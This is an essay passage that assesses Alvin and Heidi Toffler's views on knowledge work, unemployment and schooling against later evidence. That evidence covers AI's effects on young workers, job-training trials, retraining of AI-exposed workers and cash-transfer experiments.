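### Los Angeles, 1992

The Tofflers applied the theory to the riots that broke out in Los Angeles in April 1992, after a jury failed to convict the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. *What's Behind L.A. Riots?* (1992), in the Los Angeles Times, summarized their essay for the June issue of the magazine World Monitor. In their view the riots reflected a dangerous new kind of racism and "a new, far more intractable kind of unemployment". Industry had once employed immigrants but had largely kept African Americans as "the last reserve of the labor force". Now the industrial jobs were disappearing too. The day before the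 riots, the newspaper had published a list of California's top hundred companies, and the Tofflers noticed that it included no smokestack industries. The leading companies made drugs, software, semiconductors and medical scanners, and had no jobs for unskilled workers of any colour.

The area's history supports part of this. General Motors, Firestone and Goodyear had all closed plants in or near South Central Los Angeles by the early 1980s. But in 1992 the country was also recovering slowly from a recession, and southern California was losing aerospace jobs because of defence cuts. Toffler had listed aerospace among the most advanced industries in *The Third Wave*, so a lack of Third Wave skills cannot explain why its engineers were out of work.

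Two readers had already attacked the argument in letters the newspaper printed in May. In *Third Wave Economy*, Stone objected to the Tofflers' statement that the new economy lacked enough routine factory jobs for "the Rodney Kings of this world". He asked whether they had ever spoken to King, and why anyone should assume that King could do only mindless work. He wrote that, for all they knew, King could do a Third Wave job quite well, "if only one were available".

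That last remark is a serious objection to the theory. If there are too few jobs, or if employers turn down Black applicants who could do them, training will not help much. The 1990s partly supported Stone's view. American unemployment fell from 7.5 percent in 1992 to 4 percent in 2000, and among Black workers it fell from about 14 percent to less than 8 percent. Employers short of staff hired people they had previously turned away, without millions of them first becoming programmers. This suggests that much of the unemployment of 1992 was easier to reduce than it looked. But the Black rate was still about twice the white rate in 2000, and a job in a warehouse or a restaurant often paid less than the tyre plant had.

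Gardner, in another letter headed *Third Wave Economy*, worried about people who would never acquire the right skills. She foresaw a class structure based solely on "inborn talents", in which a technical elite would benefit from the Third Wave and everyone else would be left behind. The Tofflers thought that society could spread knowledge more widely, so they would not have accepted that talent alone determined people's prospects. In a review of *Creating a New Civilization*, Weiss (1996) wrote that without specific plans for education reform, an educated elite might gain exclusive control of the most important resources. Although parents cannot leave their children knowledge as they might leave them a farm, they can pay for good schools.

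Part of the Tofflers' answer in *Creating a New Civilization* was to create more service jobs, such as child care, care of the elderly and repairs. This is sensible, but it weakens their theory of unemployment. If many of these jobs take only modest training, unskilled people can find work, and the harder problem is what the work pays. The couple suggested raising productivity in services and inventing new forms of collective bargaining.

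### When the machine has the knowledge

Toffler's case for the cognitariat assumed that employers who wanted knowledge would have to hire people who had it. In chapter 14 of *The Third Wave*, he expected computers to "enhance our mind-power" much as earlier machines had enhanced muscle-power. He argued that people find it hard to think about more than a few causes at once, while a computer could trace hundreds of them through a problem such as urban decay, and might even suggest imaginative solutions. He asked whether machines would take over and whether human minds would waste away, but thought it naive to assume the worst. He wrote that human intelligence, imagination and intuition would remain "far more important than the machine" for "the foreseeable decades".

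That forecast held for at least thirty years. But the same chapter describes how a machine could make workers easier to replace. Toffler imagined that people who could not read would work as repairmen, machine operators or airline reservation clerks, because a computer's voice would tell them what to do at each step. He saw this as a way into work for people whom employers had shut out. It would be, but it would also let an employer replace an experienced repairman with almost anyone who could follow instructions.

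Others at the time did expect machines to compete with experts. The Los Angeles Times article about the riots also reported a prediction by Caltech professor John Hopfield that computers would be "smarter" than people within 25 years. They would make better medical diagnoses, argue legal theory and drive trucks. The writer concluded that the uneducated were not the only ones who should worry about joblessness.

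Romer's distinction between skills and designs helps explain what AI changes. A lawyer's skill is rival, so a firm that wants twice as much of it has to hire a second lawyer. Once software can do part of the lawyer's work, that part becomes more like a design, which the firm can use in a hundred cases at once for the cost of the computing. Knowledge is still the central resource, as Toffler said, but whoever owns the software may earn more from that knowledge than the people who used to supply it.

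*Generative AI at Work*, a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, shows a mild form of this. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations, and on average they resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Novices improved by about a third and the most experienced agents hardly at all, apparently because the software passed on what the best agents already did. This made the experts' skills less distinctive. The study followed people who already had jobs, so it does not show how many agents the company would want to hire later.

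In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age group in occupations ranked by AI exposure. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by the summer of 2025, while older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or gained jobs. The researchers then compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company, so that a company's bad year would not distort the result. This comparison showed a relative fall of 16 percent for the youngest workers in the November 2025 version of the paper, compared with 13 percent in the first version that August.

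The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly used it to learn or to check their own work, the researchers found no similar fall. They suggest that AI replaces the "codified" knowledge of textbooks, which is mostly what new graduates have, more easily than the "tacit" knowledge that comes with experience. If that is right, it partly vindicates Toffler's loose definition of knowledge, since the unspoken assumptions and intuition he insisted on including still make some workers hard to replace. But young workers normally acquire that kind of knowledge in the junior jobs that are disappearing.

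Critics have questioned whether AI is the cause. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the wider white-collar slump, and they could equally have put young developers out of work. A change in American tax law also made it more expensive to employ software developers from 2022. The comparison within companies removes such influences only if they affect all jobs in a company equally, and higher interest rates may well lead a company to cancel software projects but keep its receptionists. The researchers reply that the pattern remains when they leave out technology companies and computing occupations. The study also has no data on whether a particular employer used AI, because the payroll records show only people's occupations and the exposure score measures what AI could do in them.

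### Labour's share of income

Employee pay and benefits have taken a shrinking share of US gross domestic income since about 1970. One might expect that share to have held steady or risen if a growing cognitariat had the bargaining power that Toffler anticipated.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline, because the share had already dropped from about 58 percent in 1970 to between 52 and 53 percent by the early 2010s. Economists have blamed weaker unions, competition from imports and the growth of very profitable companies that employ relatively few people, but they still disagree about how much each contributed. AI may have reduced the share further since 2022, but the national figure cannot show this, because the share also drops when profits or rents rise for other reasons. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, since wages can rise while profits rise faster. The figure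 also combines the pay of programmers and packers, so it cannot show which group's share has fallen.

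## Did he think retraining would be enough?

Toffler expected people to keep learning throughout their working lives, but he did not think that would be enough. He also wanted different schools, decent public assistance for the jobless, more respect for service jobs and a new kind of union. He still ranked knowledge above money as a cure for unemployment. Governments have since spent decades retraining people, and economists have measured how their pay changed.

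### Obsoledge

The Tofflers called knowledge that change has made false or useless "obsoledge". Toffler told strategy+business that every piece of knowledge has a limited shelf life, and that companies and governments base many daily decisions on outdated ideas. In Edutopia's *Reshaping Learning from the Ground Up* (2007), an interview about schools, he said that obsoledge had piled up more slowly when change was slower, and that the skill of using a particular gadget might now last five years or five minutes.

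Suppose that each year a worker loses 5 percent of whatever college knowledge is still useful, because it goes out of date. After twenty years, about 36 percent of the original knowledge is still useful. At 10 percent a year, only about 12 percent is. To keep the same stock of useful knowledge, the worker has to learn as much each year as goes out of date, so doubling the rate doubles the amount of study needed.

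In a 2020 paper, the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray found something similar in American pay. Graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start with a large pay advantage over other graduates but lose more than half of it within ten years. Deming and Noray attribute the decline to new skills replacing the ones the graduates had learned.

In 1970, Toffler already wanted education that adults could enter and leave throughout their lives, because knowledge was going out of date faster and people were living longer. He also saw less reason to keep young people in school full time.

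Caulfield (2014), in *A Pedagogy of the Edges (or, the Wrong Robots)*, objects that earlier generations kept learning too, since a cobbler, a physicist or a reporter surely learned throughout a career. He adds that "unlearning" is just learning. He is right about the cobbler, but Toffler's argument requires only that people now have to learn faster. And if obsoledge (obsolete knowledge) is real, "unlearning" does differ from learning, because a doctor can read about a new treatment and go on prescribing the old one out of habit.

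### Who said it about the illiterate?

Toffler probably never made his best-known remark about learning in its popular form, which holds that the illiterate of the 21st century will be those who "cannot learn, unlearn, and relearn", not those who cannot read and write. WIST (2020), a website that traces quotations, found that the popular version joins two sentences from page 414 of *Future Shock*. In one, Toffler recommends teaching students "how to learn, unlearn and relearn". In the other, he quotes Herbert Gerjuoy, a psychologist at the Human Resources Research Organization, who said that tomorrow's illiterate would be "the man who has not learned how to learn".

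Other attributions are less reliable. Goodreads' *Powershift Quotes*, which readers compile, credits the whole line to that book, while an old Wikipedia article on Toffler credits it to *Rethinking the Future*, a 1990s collection of business essays. Spinuzzi finds that the three verbs recur on page 206 of *Powershift*, in a passage about what workers must do, but his notes don't mention illiteracy there.

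The difference matters because the original sentences are instructions to schools. Gerjuoy listed what "the new education" had to teach, including how to judge whether information is true and how to look at a problem from a new direction. The popular version leaves out the schools and makes people solely responsible for failing to keep up.

### Schools for factory workers

Toffler thought schools were badly placed to teach any of this because industry had shaped them to produce factory workers. *The Third Wave* describes an "overt curriculum" of reading, arithmetic and a little history, and beneath it a "covert curriculum" of punctuality, obedience and repetitive work. Early English factory owners had found it nearly impossible to turn adults from farms and workshops into useful factory hands, so it helped to start with children. Toffler still called mass education a humanizing step. Heidi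 Toffler told Dusharme that the system produced "lightly lettered workers", and that employers turned better-educated people away as overqualified.

Watters (2015), who writes about education technology, calls this "invented history" and cites Toffler as an early example. The dates mostly support her. Prussia made elementary schooling compulsory in 1763, when most Prussians lived off the land. England industrialized first but did not make attendance compulsory everywhere until 1880. Toffler later said that American business leaders had pushed for public schools late in the nineteenth century, against the wishes of many parents who needed their children to work. But Massachusetts had required attendance since 1852, and *The Third Wave* itself quotes a group of New York workingmen who in 1829 ranked education next to life and liberty.

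A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. In 1976 the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued that American schools rewarded the habits employers wanted, whatever the schools' founders had intended. That would be enough for Toffler, who wanted to know whether schools suited the new economy.

### Ten miles an hour

*Revolutionary Wealth* calls the problem de-synchronization, meaning that some institutions change much faster than others that depend on them. The Tofflers imagined a policeman with a radar gun timing American institutions as they drove past. Business went by at 100 miles an hour and the public schools at 10. According to Goodreads' *Revolutionary Wealth Quotes*, the political system went at three, "with frequent rest stops". Bacon's Rebellion, a blog about Virginia politics, lists grass-roots organizations close behind business, then families, with unions and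 government agencies further back.

The trouble with retraining is delay. Suppose a skill stays useful for six years. If a college takes two years to approve a course and hire a teacher, and students take two more to finish, the first graduates get only two years' use of the skill. A company that trains its own staff in three months gets almost six years' use.

The speeds are only illustrations, and they vary between tellings. In a 2008 interview with ThinkAdvisor, Toffler put the public sector at up to 15 miles an hour and called education his worst example of de-synchronization. He also accepted that some de-synchronization was necessary, because a perfectly synchronized economy would be dead. Being slow to add new courses can even protect students. In 2023 employers were advertising well-paid jobs for "prompt engineers", who specialized in wording requests to AI models. A college that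 had rushed to create a prompt engineering degree would have produced its first graduates after most of those jobs had gone.

### What he wanted instead

Toffler's remedy for standardized schooling was to individualize it. *Future Shock* proposed courses two or three weeks long, classes with several teachers and one student, lessons from working accountants and carpenters, and curricula that schools would treat as temporary. By 2007 he wanted schools open 24 hours a day, where children started at different ages and teachers left for a few years to do other work. He told Edutopia that this was utopian and that he did not know how to bring it about. In Entrepreneur's *New School* (2006), he described a more modest version, with three days a week of ordinary school and two of community service and some other activity.

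Software has made individual teaching cheaper, but it doesn't always help people learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice did 48 percent better than others while practising, but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

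Toffler also wanted companies to teach. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Tofflers suggested in their 1992 essay on the Los Angeles riots that corporations might "adopt 11-year-olds" and train them for Third Wave work, acting as "para-parents" alongside the children's real parents where possible. This seems at odds with his complaint that schools had fitted children to the needs of employers. A company would also have to guess what skills it will need in ten years' time and pay to teach them to a child who may take them to a competitor. Employers have much better reasons to train the staff they already have.

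His other proposals concerned people whom training might not reach. Besides public assistance and new kinds of union, the Tofflers wanted service jobs to be more respected. They objected to dismissing the whole sector as "hamburger flipping", and thought teaching or working in a hospital radiology department deserved the respect that people had reserved for manufacturing.

Their hope of raising service pay through higher productivity is harder to fulfil. The American economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that some services are hard to speed up because the worker's time is much of what the customer is buying. A nursing home can double the number of residents per carer, but few families would consider the care improved. Better pay for carers therefore depends largely on how much families or taxpayers will spend, so it is partly a matter of allocating wealth after all.

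### What training does for earnings

The Tofflers wrote in *Revolutionary Wealth* that a tiny fraction of research spending should go to laboratories for designing and testing new institutions. Randomized trials of job training come fairly close to this. Researchers use a lottery to decide which applicants get a place, so those who get one and those who don't should be otherwise alike, and any later difference in average pay should come from the programme.

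In the largest early American trial, researchers followed about 20,000 applicants to programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act in the late 1980s. Over the next 30 months, women offered a place earned about $1,200 more in total than women who were not, a gain of roughly 10 percent. Men gained about $1,000, or 5 percent, and young people gained nothing. These sums are useful to people on low incomes but would not make up for losing a good clerical job.

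A trial of the programme's successor was more discouraging. The research firm Mathematica reported in 2017 that help from an employment counsellor raised people's earnings, but that also offering them money for training added nothing detectable after 30 months. Many people without the offer had found other ways to pay for courses, which would have hidden part of any benefit.

Programmes that train people for particular local industries, with employers' advice, have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several randomized trials of these programmes in 2022 and found that they raised earnings by roughly a tenth to a third. Most of the gain came from getting people into better-paid industries. But the programmes tested applicants first and turned many away, so nobody knows whether they would work as well for everyone who needs a new job.

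Even a successful trial does not fully test Toffler's claim, which was about reducing unemployment in the whole economy. If a trained applicant gets a job that an untrained one would have filled, the trial shows a gain but unemployment stays the same. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues looked for this effect in a French trial of job-search help for young graduates, published in 2013. The people who got help found jobs faster, but partly by taking jobs that others would have got, especially where jobs were scarce. Training might displace fewer people than job-search help, since trained workers can fill vacancies that nobody else could.

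### Away from AI or towards it?

The best recent evidence on workers whom AI might replace comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025). They used records of federally funded training in the United States to compare trainees' earnings with those of similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. In the first version of the paper, trainees from occupations with high AI exposure gained a good deal, but 25 percent less than those from occupations with low exposure.

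Hyman and colleagues found that workers exposed to AI gained 29 percent less when they trained for jobs that use AI heavily than when they chose more general training. In a revised version of the study, which covers 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024, the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute this mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to training in skills that complement AI.

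This supports Toffler's faith in training more than the trials do, but it rests on a weaker comparison. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than people who only want help with a job search, and matching them by age or past earnings doesn't remove that difference. The first version also found that the gains came mostly from the years when employers had the most trouble finding staff, so training may have helped because jobs were plentiful. "Exposed" describes the old occupation, and few of these people can have lost a job to AI, since most of the period came before ChatGPT.

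Hyman had earlier studied Americans who lost their jobs to imports, using the fact that some government investigators approved claims for retraining more readily than others. Over ten years, workers whose claims were approved earned about $50,000 more in total, but the yearly advantage had vanished by the end of the decade. Toffler would probably have said that the new skills had become outdated too, and that one course could not last a whole career.

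Employers expect to do some of the retraining themselves, though this won't help people they never hire. In Liberty Street Economics' *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that most local firms expecting to use AI planned to retrain staff, and far fewer planned to change how many they employed. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) describes a similar result a year later. It also cites a Dallas Fed survey in which 10 percent of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers, and notes that the reduction in hiring was concentrated in jobs requiring a degree.

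In McKinsey's forecast, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the 11 million Americans who may need a new occupation, or around 1.6 million people, could move with little or no retraining. Almost half face what they call an "unpaved" pathway, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra qualifications to obtain. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from a consultancy's model and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of reorganization.

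The report also found that about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential such as a degree or licence. Some of these requirements protect the public, but others are only employers' preferences. A person who could already do the work doesn't need more knowledge, and a company could fill the vacancy by dropping the requirement from its advertisement.

### What should people learn?

Retraining also requires someone to know which skills will be worth having. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that American undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6 percent this autumn. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), which uses the same organization's data, reports that enrolment in computing fell by more than 12 percent. Computing was until recently one of the fastest-growing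 subjects, and politicians had spent years telling people to learn to code. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the influences on enrolment, although enrolment counts cannot show why students chose other subjects.

Students may be right to leave computing, but one who starts a degree now will finish in about 2030. Students also left the field after the technology crash of 2000, and by 2009 American colleges were awarding over a third fewer computing degrees than in 2004. Smartphones and cloud computing then sharply increased demand for programmers. This time could be different, because AI can do much of the programming.

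Toffler was no better at guessing which skills would be needed. In *Future Shock* he wanted to start training young people at once, some of them from nursery school, for life in undersea communities. But this was part of a sensible proposal that a society should teach a wide variety of skills because it cannot know which ones it will need. He also wanted all students to learn how to learn, whatever else they studied. Teaching a variety of skills protects a society better than it protects each person in it. A few thousand surplus undersea specialists would be a small loss to a country, but each of them would have spent years on training they couldn't use.

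### Money instead of courses

Some people conclude that governments should worry less about skills and more about income. A company can copy software instantly, while a college has to retrain clerks one at a time. If AI learned new occupations faster than people could, workers might retrain repeatedly and still not find well-paid work. They would then need either payments from the state or part ownership of the software.

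Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed shared ownership in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5 percent of their market value. Landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land, and a national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. The payments would grow as companies became more valuable, even if wages did not rise. Alaska has run a small version since 1982, paying residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, but it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, too little to live on.

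A larger American experiment gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, so most of the money still raised their total income. Younger people showed some signs of getting more education or training, but the researchers found no clear increase overall. This is a point in the Tofflers' favour, because it suggests that cash alone is not enough to build skills.

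Supporters of training can also point to the cost. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would take more than $3 trillion, close to half of what the federal government now spends. Paying the same amount to McKinsey's 11 million would cost about $130 billion. That is affordable, but employers in health care and construction may well want to hire these people. While unemployment is at 4 percent, it makes more sense to help them into those jobs than to assume there will be none. This argument would be much weaker if AI and robots began to fill the vacancies.

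The Tofflers treated retraining and income support as complementary, since someone who has lost a job needs something to live on during a course. Sweden has combined the two since 2022, after an agreement between employers and unions. Mid-career workers can study for up to 44 weeks while the state pays most of them 80 percent of their wages, up to a limit. So many people applied at first that some courses began before the government agency had decided whether to pay the applicants.
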